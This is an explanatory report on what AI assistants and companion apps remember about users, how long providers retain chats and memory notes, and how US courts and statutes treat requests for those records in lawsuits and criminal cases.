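# Who may read an AI assistant's memory of its user: lawsuits, divorce, death and government requests

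## What does an AI assistant remember, and who holds the record?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary conversation. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Companion apps such as Luka's Replika use the same kind of technology to play a friend or partner. Early versions began every conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Most now carry information about the user from one session to the next, and someone who has used one daily for a couple of years may well have left a fairly full account of their health, work, money and family.

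An opponent in a lawsuit, a spouse in a custody dispute, the executor of an estate or the police may want to read that account. Whether they can depends on law that courts and legislatures mostly made with letters, email and bank records in mind. It also depends on what the provider (the company that runs the assistant) stores, in how many places, and for how long.

### From a remark to a profile

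Assistant memory, meaning everything an assistant or companion keeps about a user beyond one session, has three layers. Suppose a user writes that they have barely slept since moving house and wants help complaining to the landlord about noise. The *conversation log* contains that message and the drafted complaint, word for word. A *saved memory* is a short note that the system stores for later conversations. In this case, it might record that the user has moved and lives in a noisy building. The *inferred profile* contains conclusions the user never stated, such as that they have insomnia. The layers overlap in practice, since a saved memory can contain an inference.

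Sending a message automatically stores it on the provider's servers. Software then extracts details worth keeping and saves them separately. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes how this second step has changed. When ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, the system wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that goes through many past chats and builds a running picture of the user. The 2026 version relies on this process far more heavily and revises the picture over time. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note that the user went. Such updates help ChatGPT give relevant restaurant tips, but someone who asks in October what the system had on file in June may find only the October wording.

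According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page current in late October 2026, ChatGPT looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve the response, rather than searching a user's whole history before every answer. It can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected accounts such as Gmail.

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MEMAUDIT*, write the whole passage as a chain:

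*u* → *e* → *m* → *û*

Here *u* is what is true of the user, *e* is the part the user reveals while getting help, *m* is what the system stores, and *û* is what a reader can reconstruct from the store. Information can be lost at each step. To measure the loss, the researchers ran five memory systems with 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden characteristics, and tried to reconstruct those characteristics from the stored memory alone. Reconstruction from the entire store scored about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored lower when the reader saw only the five items that the system's own search returned for each question. The reconstructions captured stable preferences well but one-off experiences poorly. A person who obtains the full store can therefore learn more than the assistant would bring up in conversation, but the information is incomplete, especially about the particular events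 that matter in most legal disputes.

### Who starts the notes

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories in its sample without being asked. The 2,050 memories came from 80 people, most of them in Europe and the rest largely in the United States, who used their right under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories and then donated them. To identify requests, the researchers searched the user's message just before each memory for words such as "remember", "store" or "forget". Only 84 memories, or 4%, followed such a request.

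A word search can miss requests in unusual phrasing, and the trigger words that Dash and colleagues list are English, although many participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. A larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), makes these problems seem minor. Zaman and Hoque examined 179,057 donated ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for misspellings, and still classed over 95% of the entries as automatic. Both studies counted individual saved notes, and the donations to the larger one date from February 2026, before the new version of dreaming. Neither study measures the continually updated picture of the user that dreaming produces, where the user presumably plays an even smaller part in starting an entry.

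Of the memory entries that Dash and colleagues examined, 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% fell into the law's specially protected categories, most often health. More than half of the participants had at least one entry in those categories, although OpenAI said in its documentation at the time that the system was trained not to record sensitive information unless asked. About 52% of entries held psychological material, such as a note that the user has a fear of failure, particularly over career decisions. These shares are approximate because a language model labelled the entries, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with human checkers about personal data only 74% of the time on average.

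Zaman and Hoque also found that about a fifth of the conversations contained personal health information, much of it about passing symptoms, which the memory system tended to condense into lasting diagnostic traits in its notes. Someone who obtained only the notes would see a medical condition, even though the log might show only short-lived symptoms.

### Where the copies are, and for how long

The provider holds the main copy of all this, and a phone or laptop mostly just displays it. OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?* states that files uploaded through the Mac app are stored in the cloud, not on the computer's disk. Anyone holding an unlocked phone with the app signed in can still scroll through the history, and users make local copies when they take screenshots or download an export.

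Users may overlook other copies of their data. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT draws on a connected app, the data it used stays with the conversation even after the user disconnects the app. If the app is an email service, the original email also remains there. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists hosting, cloud and customer-support companies among the vendors that may process or store personal data on its behalf. Under the same policy, administrators of a business account can access the content of its members' chats, so an employer can read what an employee writes about a divorce on a work account.

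Providers publish their retention rules, which differ mainly in their exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to delete a chat from their systems within 30 days after the user deletes it, subject to legal and security needs (*Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*; *How long do you store my data?*). Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, compiled Google's terms as of autumn 2025, which Google may have changed since. They also note that a court order can override any retention schedule, as one did for OpenAI that year. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, an audit of five commercial assistants, report that Replika's memory is on unless the user opts out. They also report that Replika's policy leaves users to withhold personal information themselves and does not make the retention period clear.

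| Service | If the user does nothing | After the user deletes a chat | What may stay longer | According to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Chats stay in the account indefinitely | Out of view at once, off OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Separate saved memories and files; de-identified chats; data needed for security or legal reasons | OpenAI |
| Claude | No fixed period for ordinary chats | Out of view at once, off back-end storage within 30 days | De-identified training data, up to 5 years if the user allows training; flagged chats, up to 2 years, and their safety scores, up to 7; feedback, 5 years | Anthropic |
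| Gemini (autumn 2025) | 18 months | Up to 2 months, with encrypted backups for up to 6 months | Chats that human reviewers have read, 3 years | Mireshghallah and Li |
| Replika | Not clear from its policy | Not clear from its policy | Not clear from its policy | Jarin and colleagues |

Deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete the notes that the system made from it. OpenAI tells users who want to erase a fact to remove the saved memory, the chat where they first mentioned it, and every other file or connected app in which it appears. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for another 30 days. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* likewise says that memory entries remain after the user deletes the conversation that produced them, until the user deletes them individually or resets the whole memory.

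Memory is on by default for Claude's individual plans. It omits health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in, and Anthropic excludes other subjects entirely, including criminal history and immigration status. These limits apply to the notes, but the conversation log still contains whatever the user typed.

Users can also open a temporary chat (in ChatGPT) or an incognito chat (in Claude), which adds nothing to memory. These chats can still leave a record. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and on Claude's business plans the account's owners can export incognito chats. The user must also choose the mode before typing anything. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 occasions when people wished an assistant would forget something they had told it. They point out that a temporary mode cannot help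 someone who realises only after sharing something that they want it forgotten. That person has to find the saved material and delete it piece by piece.

### What users can see and what they can erase

Hunting for stored details works only if the system shows everything it has. Jarin and colleagues tested whether systems do this. They invented two users and gave each about 83 personal attributes, from blood type to bankruptcy, choosing rare values so that a correct answer would point to the account's memory rather than a lucky guess. In June and July 2026, software ran about 3,800 sessions through free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. In one condition, the details came up in passing while the invented user asked for help with everyday tasks. In the other, the user pasted in text, such as an email, that happened to contain phrases like "remember this".

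The researchers then deleted the chat histories but left the longer-term memory in place. They compared what the user could see on the memory page with what the assistant disclosed when asked about each attribute. Averaged over the five products, the assistant disclosed more of the 83 attributes than the page showed, by 21.2 percentage points in the first condition and 25.5 points in the second.

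The gap varied widely between products. In the first condition, it was zero for Claude, 9.6 points for Replika, 30.1 for Gemini, 31.3 for ChatGPT and 34.9 for Copilot. Gemini and Copilot displayed no stored attributes, so everything they disclosed under questioning counts towards the gap. ChatGPT displayed about 40% of the attributes, but the audit found evidence that it had stored 81%. Claude stored the least, 31%, though that included every financial attribute.

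Outside testers cannot tell whether the extra material came from a hidden memory or from remnants of the deleted chats. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants to read the record, because either way the information was still on the provider's servers after it had disappeared from the user's screen. OpenAI describes the memory summary on its help page as a high-level view that may omit details.

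Finally, the researchers deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again, using both plain questions and indirect ones. All five products still sometimes answered correctly. Across both conditions and both styles of asking, the share of responses that disclosed the true value averaged 17.8% for ChatGPT, 15.4% for Replika, 10.4% for Copilot, 3.7% for Gemini and 2.1% for Claude. A few attributes, such as gender, are easy to guess, but ChatGPT also still disclosed ulcerative colitis, which is hard to guess.

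These figures do not show that any provider broke its deletion policy. OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves 30 days to finish deleting, and 48 hours is well within that. The rates are also imprecise. The audit used only two invented users and no paid accounts, and Copilot's rate under plain questioning was 23.8% in one condition and 1.9% in the other. The audit does establish that the delete button starts a process, and that some data may still be obtainable for some days afterwards.

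An assistant can also share what it remembers with other people. In a separate test, Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails on the user's behalf, and 59 of the 83 attributes appeared in at least one message to an outside recipient, although the user had not mentioned them in that conversation. The recipient then holds a copy that neither the user nor Google controls.

### Asking the user and asking the provider

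Others can demand these copies through discovery, a subpoena or a warrant. In an American civil lawsuit, *discovery* is the stage in which each side must give the other relevant material. It covers what a party has or controls, which can include an online account the party can open and download. A *subpoena* is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and is the usual way to get evidence from someone outside the case. A lawyer can often issue one without asking a judge first; a recipient who objects must ask the court to cancel or narrow it. A *warrant* is a judge's authorisation to search. To get one, the police must show probable cause, roughly a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what they may look for.

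*Privilege*, by contrast, lets a person keep certain confidential communications out of legal proceedings, such as conversations with a lawyer or psychotherapist. It protects the communication but not the underlying facts. A driver who told a lawyer about drinking three glasses of wine need not reveal that conversation, but privilege does not stop the other side from asking the driver about the wine.

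Anyone making one of these demands must decide whether to send it to the user or the provider. A user who receives the demand can object to it and withhold privileged passages before anyone else reads them. If it goes to the provider, the user may learn of it late or not at all, and the company has its own costs and reputation to consider. The Stored Communications Act, a federal statute from 1986, also limits what online services may disclose, and it does not bind the user in the same way.

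The user and the provider may hold different records. The donated files that Dash and colleagues studied contained both conversations and memory entries, and Anthropic includes all memory data in its exports, so a user can often produce a great deal. The provider may also have chats due to be erased within 30 days, safety scores, and the internet addresses and device identifiers that OpenAI routinely collects. Occasionally the user has more than the provider, because they exported data that was later deleted.

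### Neither a letter nor a diary

A conversation log resembles a diary kept on someone else's computer, except that the assistant replies. Zaman and Hoque review research suggesting that the polite, sympathetic manner of these systems lowers people's sense of risk and draws out things they would otherwise keep to themselves. The systems also ask for more details. In OpenAI's announcement, a sample answer planning the Singapore trip ends by asking for the user's exact free dates and whether the work hotel is fixed. Such questions improve the service, but they also turn a vague remark into a record with dates and places.

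The assistant also wrote much of the text. In the same sample, the user types two sentences about a work trip with a few free days at the end, and the assistant volunteers that this person dislikes cramped solo seating and has unusually strict requirements for air conditioning. The log would keep both descriptions of the user in the assistant's words, and nothing in that conversation would show whether the user had ever said either. Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the memory entries in their sample to be directly grounded in what the user had told ChatGPT. A reader who takes one of the remaining 16% as the user's own statement could be wrong.

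## Must a user hand over assistant conversations in a lawsuit?

In the United States, a user must usually hand over a conversation that is relevant to the dispute, unless they wrote it to prepare for the lawsuit. Judges apply the ordinary rules of discovery, but since February 2026 several trial courts have disagreed about how those rules apply to someone who used ChatGPT or Claude to work through a legal problem. The rules barely protect anything else people tell an assistant, so courts have had less occasion to disagree about it.

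### What the other side can ask for

The tenant in the earlier example told an assistant that they had barely slept since moving house. Suppose they sue the landlord over the noise and ask for compensation for lost sleep, and the landlord's lawyer requests the tenant's conversation logs. A state court would normally hear such a case, but many states model their procedure on the federal rules. A federal judge would approach the request roughly as follows.

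The judge would first consider relevance, because Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 lets each side demand material that bears on any claim or defence. That clearly includes messages about sleep from before and after the move, since they might show that the insomnia began before the move, but not messages about a cousin's wedding.

The judge then considers proportionality, which means weighing what the material is likely to add against the trouble of producing it. The money at stake, each side's resources and who has access to the information all count. In a noise case, a demand for every chat since 2023 would probably fail, but a demand limited to chats from the year around the move that mention sleep would have a better chance. An export function makes a long history easy to collect, but somebody still has to read it before handing it over.

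The tenant must also have "possession, custody, or control" of the record. They plainly control conversations they can download. Control is less clear for material that the memory page does not show, such as the extra details found in the audit by Jarin and colleagues. The landlord might ask the court to make the tenant question the assistant about its memory, but document discovery covers only existing documents, and the answers would be new text. The landlord could more plausibly argue that a user with a legal right to obtain their data from the provider controls whatever that right covers.

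The judge considers privilege and work product (the protection for material prepared because of a lawsuit) only after that. A party who withholds something on either ground normally has to list it and give the reason, and the judge may read the disputed pages in private.

### Keeping the record once a lawsuit is likely

The duty to preserve evidence begins when a person can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, which is often before anyone files one. For the tenant, that might be the day they ask the assistant to draft a letter threatening to sue. From then on, they have to keep the relevant records under what lawyers call a legal hold, including any that would otherwise be deleted on a schedule.

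With an assistant, a hold means not deleting or changing the relevant chats and switching off automatic deletion. Exporting a copy is also sensible. Saved memories are harder to preserve because the system may rewrite them, so the user has to copy the wording before it changes. Few people would think of this, and a court might well not expect it of someone without a lawyer.

Federal Rule 37(e) covers the loss of electronic records. It applies only if a party had a duty to keep the records, the party lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and no one can restore or replace them from another source. The rule does not apply to a deleted chat if the provider can still restore it or the user had already exported it.

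If the information can't be recovered, the consequences depend on harm and intent. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair that harm, such as allowing evidence about the deletion. The severe penalties require a finding that the party meant to deprive the opponent of the information. The judge may then presume that the lost material was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against that party. A tenant who cleared old chats long before any dispute has broken no duty, but one who clears them the evening after the landlord's lawyer asks for them gives the judge strong evidence of intent.

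### The thirty-one documents in Heppner

In 2025, after receiving a grand jury subpoena, Bradley Heppner, the former chairman of the financial company GWG Holdings, used Claude to write reports on what federal prosecutors might charge him with and how he could respond. His lawyers had not asked for the reports. When the FBI arrested him that November, agents searched his home and took papers and devices containing about 31 documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers claimed that the documents were legally protected, and the government agreed to set them aside until a judge ruled.

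In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read all the documents. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. In Rakoff's view, the documents failed at least two of these requirements and perhaps all three.

Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff said that this alone settled the question of privilege. Some commentators had argued that typing into an assistant is more like using an online word processor than talking to somebody. Rakoff replied that writing a document in a word processor does not make it privileged, and that the recognised privileges all depend on a trusting relationship between humans.

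Rakoff also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality under Anthropic's privacy policy of February 2025. In that policy, Anthropic told users that it collected both what they typed and what Claude answered, used this material for training, and might disclose it to third parties, including government regulators. The policy also allowed disclosure in connection with disputes or litigation even when no subpoena required it.

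Rakoff found it harder to decide the purpose of the exchanges, since Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude so that he could talk to them. But he had done so on his own initiative, so the test was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. If the lawyers had directed the work, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent, as an accountant does when helping a lawyer understand a client's books. The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later gave them to his lawyers. If he had typed in anything the lawyers had told him in confidence, he had given up the privilege in that too.

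Rakoff also rejected the work-product claim, because he read the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking and Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared nor requested the documents. They conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy when Heppner wrote them, though the documents affected it later. The defence also cited a criminal procedure rule that exempts a defendant's own case papers from pretrial discovery. Rakoff found the rule irrelevant because agents had seized the documents under a warrant whose validity nobody challenged.

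The privacy-policy reasoning has attracted the most criticism. Two Texas litigators, Schwegmann and Barnes (2026), object in *What the Feds Took, Texas May Protect* that email and cloud-storage companies reserve much the same rights, so taking such clauses at face value would leave little of what people write on a computer confidential. This is a good objection, but it would not have saved Heppner's claim to attorney–client privilege, because Claude is not a lawyer. The court also did not discuss in its opinion whether Heppner's own account settings allowed training.

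### Rulings that protected the user's preparation

On the day Rakoff announced his decision from the bench, Anthony Patti (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, reached the opposite result in a civil case, *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* Sohyon Warner was suing the company Gilbarco without a lawyer, and Gilbarco demanded everything about her use of AI tools in connection with the lawsuit. Patti refused to order her to produce it, holding that the material was irrelevant or at best marginal, that producing it would be disproportionate, and that it was her work product in any case.

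Gilbarco argued that Warner had given up work-product protection by using ChatGPT. Patti answered that a person loses this protection by disclosing material to an adversary, or in a way that makes an adversary likely to get it. He added that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background. The ruling carries a little less weight than its many citations suggest, because Patti had already found Gilbarco's motion too late and gave these reasons as an alternative ground.

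Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) gave a fuller argument in March in a Colorado case, *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* Archie Morgan, also without a lawyer, was suing a former employer for discrimination. The judge started from the text of Federal Rule 26(b)(3), which protects material prepared for litigation "by or for another party or its representative". This covers a party's own work as well as a lawyer's. Before 1970 some courts protected only lawyers' work, and the rule-makers changed the wording that year to end the restriction. Courts have since applied the rule to diaries and notebooks in which people without lawyers worked out their cases.

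She then asked whether using an AI tool destroys the protection. She reasoned that nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's system, and courts have held in search-and-seizure cases that this does not by itself end a person's expectation of privacy. In her view, the case for privacy is arguably stronger for chat systems than for email, because they encourage candour and simulate empathy. The other side is also very unlikely to obtain the chats unless a court compels their disclosure. The possibility of a court order cannot itself count as disclosure to an adversary, even though compelled disclosure was what the parties in these cases were fighting over. If it did, work-product protection would not exist, because a court can also order someone to hand over a paper in a desk drawer.

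Morgan still had to name any AI tool he had used with his former employer's confidential documents. He had not shown how the name would reveal his strategy, and the company needed the name to trace its documents. The judge also barred both sides from putting confidential material into any AI service unless the provider's contract forbade training on it, restricted sharing it and allowed it to be deleted. She acknowledged that this would rule out most cheap or free tools and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

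Both of these litigants represented themselves. Tate Group Automotive had lawyers in its commercial dispute, but one of its executives, Kris Tate, used ChatGPT to think through the dispute, apparently without the lawyers' direction. On June 3, 2026, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court reviewed the conversations privately and let the company withhold most of them. He agreed with the Michigan and Colorado rulings and, as Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports, expressly rejected the reasoning in *Heppner*.

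The company did have to produce certain pages that were not work product. It also had to disclose the discovery material it had shared with ChatGPT, including documents the other side had supplied under a confidentiality order. According to *Your Protective Order Wasn’t Written for ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, that meant identifying each document by its page-stamp number. ACEDS points out that such a list shows which documents an opponent thought important. Dorfman left open whether sharing the confidential documents with ChatGPT had broken the order. It may have, since such orders typically bar disclosure to anyone outside a fixed list of people, adversary or not.

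One day later, in *Assini v Hayward*, Justice Rhonda Fischer (2026) of a New York trial court protected another litigant who had no lawyer. The plaintiffs had subpoenaed the AI provider, and separate rules apply to such demands. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026), a law firm's survey of these cases, reports that Fischer adopted the Colorado reasoning and cancelled the subpoenas entirely.

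### Where the courts actually disagree

In *Heppner*, Rakoff held that disclosure to Claude would forfeit attorney–client privilege. His work-product ruling rests on the lawyers' lack of involvement and does not mention disclosure to Claude. Lawyers nonetheless often describe the split as a disagreement over whether telling a machine something counts as telling an adversary. Foley & Lardner describe it that way and place *Heppner* on the side that using AI gives up work-product protection. *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, an article from the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association in New York, reads the case similarly and defends the result.

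Schwegmann and Barnes correctly separate two questions. A court must first decide whether the chat was work product. If it was, the court then decides whether that protection was lost. The court in *Heppner* addressed only the first question.

Disclosure affects the two protections differently because they serve different purposes. Privilege encourages clients to speak freely to a lawyer in confidence, so telling an outsider normally ends it. Work-product protection stops one side from using the other's preparation, so it survives showing a draft to a friend unless the friend is likely to pass it to the opponent. So the Michigan and Colorado judges did not really need to decide whether ChatGPT is a tool or a conversation partner, because even a human in its place would not have been the adversary.

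The remaining dispute concerns people like Heppner and Tate, who have lawyers but consult an assistant on their own. ACEDS attributes Tate's success to the word "party" in the Texas rule and warns against relying on the decision elsewhere. But the federal civil rule contains the same word, as Dominguez Braswell stressed in the Colorado opinion, which distinguished *Heppner* partly because it was a criminal case, outside that rule. This may not help a civil litigant who comes before Rakoff, because he also declined to follow *Shih v. Petal Card*, a civil case in his own district where the court protected a party's material without considering whether a lawyer had directed it. The text of the federal rule favours the user, but as of June 2026 ACEDS knew of no federal court that had protected a represented party's use of an assistant without a lawyer's direction.

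Appeals courts have not settled the question. Spencer Fane said in late July that they had yet to resolve it, and the Texas decision is provisional, so either side could ask the judge to revisit it. A jury convicted Heppner of four counts on May 7, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US v. Heppner, 25 Cr. 503* case page. Kelly (2026), in *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*, reported that he planned to appeal. Defendants ordinarily appeal after sentencing, which the court postponed in October without setting a new date. Even if he appeals, the appeals court could avoid the question, for instance by finding that the documents did not affect the verdict.

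### When protected work becomes evidence

A litigant can also lose protection by relying on the AI-assisted work in court. In a California lawsuit against Anthropic, a judge treated the prompts used in an investigation as a lawyer's opinion work product, the most strongly protected kind. But *Your AI Prompts Aren’t Thinking* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) explains that a party that wanted to present such an investigation through witnesses had to produce all the prompts and outputs behind it, including the attempts that found nothing. The opponent needed them to cross-examine the witnesses properly.

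Expert witnesses face a similar rule. In May 2026, a Connecticut magistrate judge in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* ordered disclosure of the prompts an expert had used to narrow down the documents behind a report, according to Spencer Fane. That order was on hold in July while a district judge considered an objection. In early December, Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reported a district judge's ruling that the prompts an expert's team used to choose documents for review are part of the basis for the expert's opinions. Nobody in that case had kept a complete record of the prompts.

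An opponent may also obtain work product by showing that they have a substantial need for it and cannot get its equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. Lawyers' opinions have extra protection against such a showing. Dominguez Braswell noted that a party's own impressions do not get this extra protection under the federal rule, so a user who works alone with an assistant has less protection than one whose lawyer writes the prompts.

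### Ordinary confiding

Even the most protective of these decisions covers only material prepared because of a lawsuit. That might include the tenant's request for help with a legal claim, but it does not include the messages about lying awake that they wrote months before any dispute, or a message they sent during the lawsuit only because they wanted company.

The protection in *Warner* is narrow. In the same order that shielded Warner's AI material, Judge Patti required her to sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor. If she had told ChatGPT what she told the therapists, his work-product reasoning would not have covered those chats, because she would not have written them to prepare her case. Judge Rakoff's insistence on a human relationship also makes it hard to claim the privilege that protects conversations with a therapist.

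Dominguez Braswell came closest to recognising an interest in confiding in an assistant when she wrote that users can reasonably expect some privacy when using systems that foster trust. She used the point to explain why Morgan kept the protection he already had under Rule 26, which someone who was never preparing for litigation would not have.

A user asked to hand over conversations can object that the request is irrelevant or disproportionate, and can ask the judge to limit who reads the material. The judge might confine the request to certain months or subjects, or let the user's own lawyer pick out the relevant passages. These limits keep an opponent from reading through years of private conversations, but they do little to protect an intimate message that bears directly on the case.

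Spencer Fane advises people to keep litigation chats in a separate account, so that a court can distinguish them from other chats. Memory features make this separation harder. An assistant that draws on past chats may store a note about legal strategy beside one about food allergies, and may bring either into a later conversation. The rulings described here dealt with conversations and documents, not saved memories. A note that summarises a protected chat ought to share its protection, since an opponent could otherwise learn the strategy from the summary. But that protection could be disputed, because the rule covers material that somebody prepared for litigation, and the system wrote the note to personalise later answers.

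### From disclosure to evidence

A party that obtains a record in discovery may still be unable to use it as evidence. Rule 26 expressly allows discovery of material that would not be admissible. The lawyers on Barclay Damon's *Cyber Sip* podcast said the government could read Heppner's documents, but the judge could still keep them out of the trial.

The Federal Rules of Evidence make it fairly easy to use a user's own words against them. The hearsay rule generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true, but it does not apply to a party's own statement when the opposing party offers it. If the tenant typed that the insomnia began two years before the move, the landlord can offer that sentence as evidence that it did.

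The landlord must still produce enough evidence that the tenant wrote the message, which may be harder if a household shares a tablet. The judge can exclude a message if its risk of misleading or inflaming greatly outweighs its value as proof, a real concern when the user was writing fiction or role-playing with a companion app. If the landlord quotes one line, the tenant can insist that the court also see any other parts that should in fairness be considered with it. Courts usually admit the assistant's replies as context for what the user typed.

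Users have a harder time offering their own chats as evidence, because only the opponent can use the exemption. Some exceptions help, including one for a person's statement of a condition they are feeling at the time. The tenant could probably use "I can't sleep and the music is still going", typed while the music was playing. "I hardly slept last month" would fall outside this exception because it describes a past condition.

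### Notes the assistant wrote

Now suppose the landlord finds a saved memory that reads "User has long-standing insomnia", but no message in which the tenant said so. The tenant did not write that sentence. The landlord might argue that the tenant adopted it by leaving it on the memory page, but would need some sign that the tenant had seen it and agreed. The argument is weak for notes that few users ever check, and hopeless for an inferred profile the product never displays.

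Hearsay law does not clearly exclude the note either, because it covers only what a person asserts. In 2015 the federal appeals court for the western states held, in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, that a map marker and coordinates that Google Earth generated automatically were not hearsay. The court said that concerns about a machine's accuracy are a matter of authentication, where the party offering the output may have to show that the process produces accurate results.

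That showing should be difficult to make for a memory note. Google Earth places a marker by a fixed calculation that anyone can repeat, but a language model writes a note by condensing casual conversation. Its designers want notes that improve later answers, so a wrong guess about insomnia may do the product little harm. The studies by Dash and colleagues and by Zaman and Hoque both found notes that went beyond what users had said.

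Courts should treat such a note as a lead. The landlord's lawyer can use it to look for the underlying conversation, or ask the tenant under oath when the insomnia began. A party who wants to prove the content of a writing must normally produce the writing itself, so a landlord who wants to prove what the tenant typed should produce the conversation log rather than the note. If the landlord offers the note to prove that the tenant has insomnia, the court should require evidence that the system draws such conclusions reliably. If the log no longer exists, the judge should be even more cautious, because nobody can check the note against it.

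Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same evidence from a human witness would count as expert testimony. Such evidence would have to meet the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments. An assistant's conclusion that a tenant has a sleep disorder would probably fall under the rule, but a note that the tenant lives in a noisy building would not, since any neighbour could testify to that.

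Rule 707 is still a draft. The federal judiciary's rules committee published it in August 2025 and took public comments until February 2026. It would also need approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress would then have time to block it, so it could not take effect before December 2027. Until then, judges must assess an assistant's notes under the general rules on authentication, relevance and unfair prejudice.

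## Can an opponent get the record from the company instead?

An opponent who suspects that a user has deleted or withheld conversations may want the provider's copy. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act probably bars the provider from handing over the text without the user's consent. But Congress passed the Act in 1986, and *Colorado Lawyer*'s "From Prompt to Production" (2026) found no reported decision on whether it covers chatbot conversations. The Act also seems to have played little part in the best-known dispute over chatbot records, a copyright case in which a court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations.

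### Why email companies can refuse

Section 2702 of the Act forbids companies that offer communication or storage services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of users' communications, unless an exception applies. One exception allows disclosure to police who follow the Act's procedures, which generally require a warrant for contents. Another allows disclosure with the user's consent. The Act has no exception for civil lawsuits, and courts have refused to add one.

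In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple subpoenaed an email provider to find out who had leaked its product plans to news websites. A California appeals court held the subpoena unenforceable. Two years later a federal court in Virginia cancelled an insurer's subpoena to AOL for the emails of two witnesses. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), a federal court in California applied the same rule to private messages on Facebook and MySpace.

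The rule protects only contents, and the Act lets a provider give private parties other information about an account, such as the subscriber's name, login times and internet addresses. If the Act covers ChatGPT, the landlord in the earlier example might learn from OpenAI that the tenant used it at three in the morning, but not what the tenant typed. The Act also applies only to services offered to the public, so it would not protect a log on an assistant that an employer runs solely for its own staff.

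An opponent usually has to get the contents through the account holder. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a company that supplied the city's pagers held the messages on its servers. The court held that the company could not answer a civil subpoena, but that the city controlled the messages because it could request them under its contract. The court ordered the city to authorise their release. In *Al Noaimi v. Zaid* (2012), a federal court in Kansas similarly made a litigant consent to the release of stored emails. *Colorado Lawyer* predicts that courts will treat chatbot histories the same way and advises lawyers to send their requests to the user.

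This route can reach material that the user cannot see or export. A user who defies an order to consent risks the court's penalties. The provider may still resist, because the Act permits a company to disclose contents with consent but does not require it to.

### Fitting a chatbot into a statute from 1986

The Act protects communications held by two classes of service. Congress had in mind early email systems and the outside computer firms that stored and processed records for businesses such as hospitals.

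| | Electronic communication service | Remote computing service |
|---|---|---|
| What the company offers | The ability to send or receive electronic communications | Computer storage or processing for the public |
| Which contents the Act protects | Those in "electronic storage", defined as temporary storage during transmission or storage for backup | Those the company holds for a customer solely to provide storage or processing |
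| Difficulty for a chatbot | The company is one end of the exchange, and a chat history is neither temporary nor obviously a backup | The company may also use the chats for its own purposes, such as training |

A company can belong to both classes. Lawyers at a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many AI chatbots probably do.

Before reaching the classes, a court would have to decide whether a prompt is a communication at all, given that no person receives it. Stephanie Pell, a former federal prosecutor, and Richard Salgado, who spent 13 years as a Google director handling law enforcement and security matters, say that it is. In a passage reproduced in Stanford University lecture slides, they argue that Congress defined "electronic communication" broadly enough to include data that people upload for their own use.

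Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, adds that courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years. They have also counted search terms and online form entries as contents. She argues that the assistant's answers count too, because the Act defines contents as information about a communication's "substance, purport, or meaning".

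These arguments deal well with the lack of a human on the other side of the conversation, but they do not show that the company is the kind of provider the law covers. In the early 2000s, federal courts held that Amazon and the airline JetBlue did not become electronic communication services by receiving customers' data through their websites. Both companies used the internet to sell something else. One could likewise describe a chatbot company as a participant in the conversation rather than its carrier.

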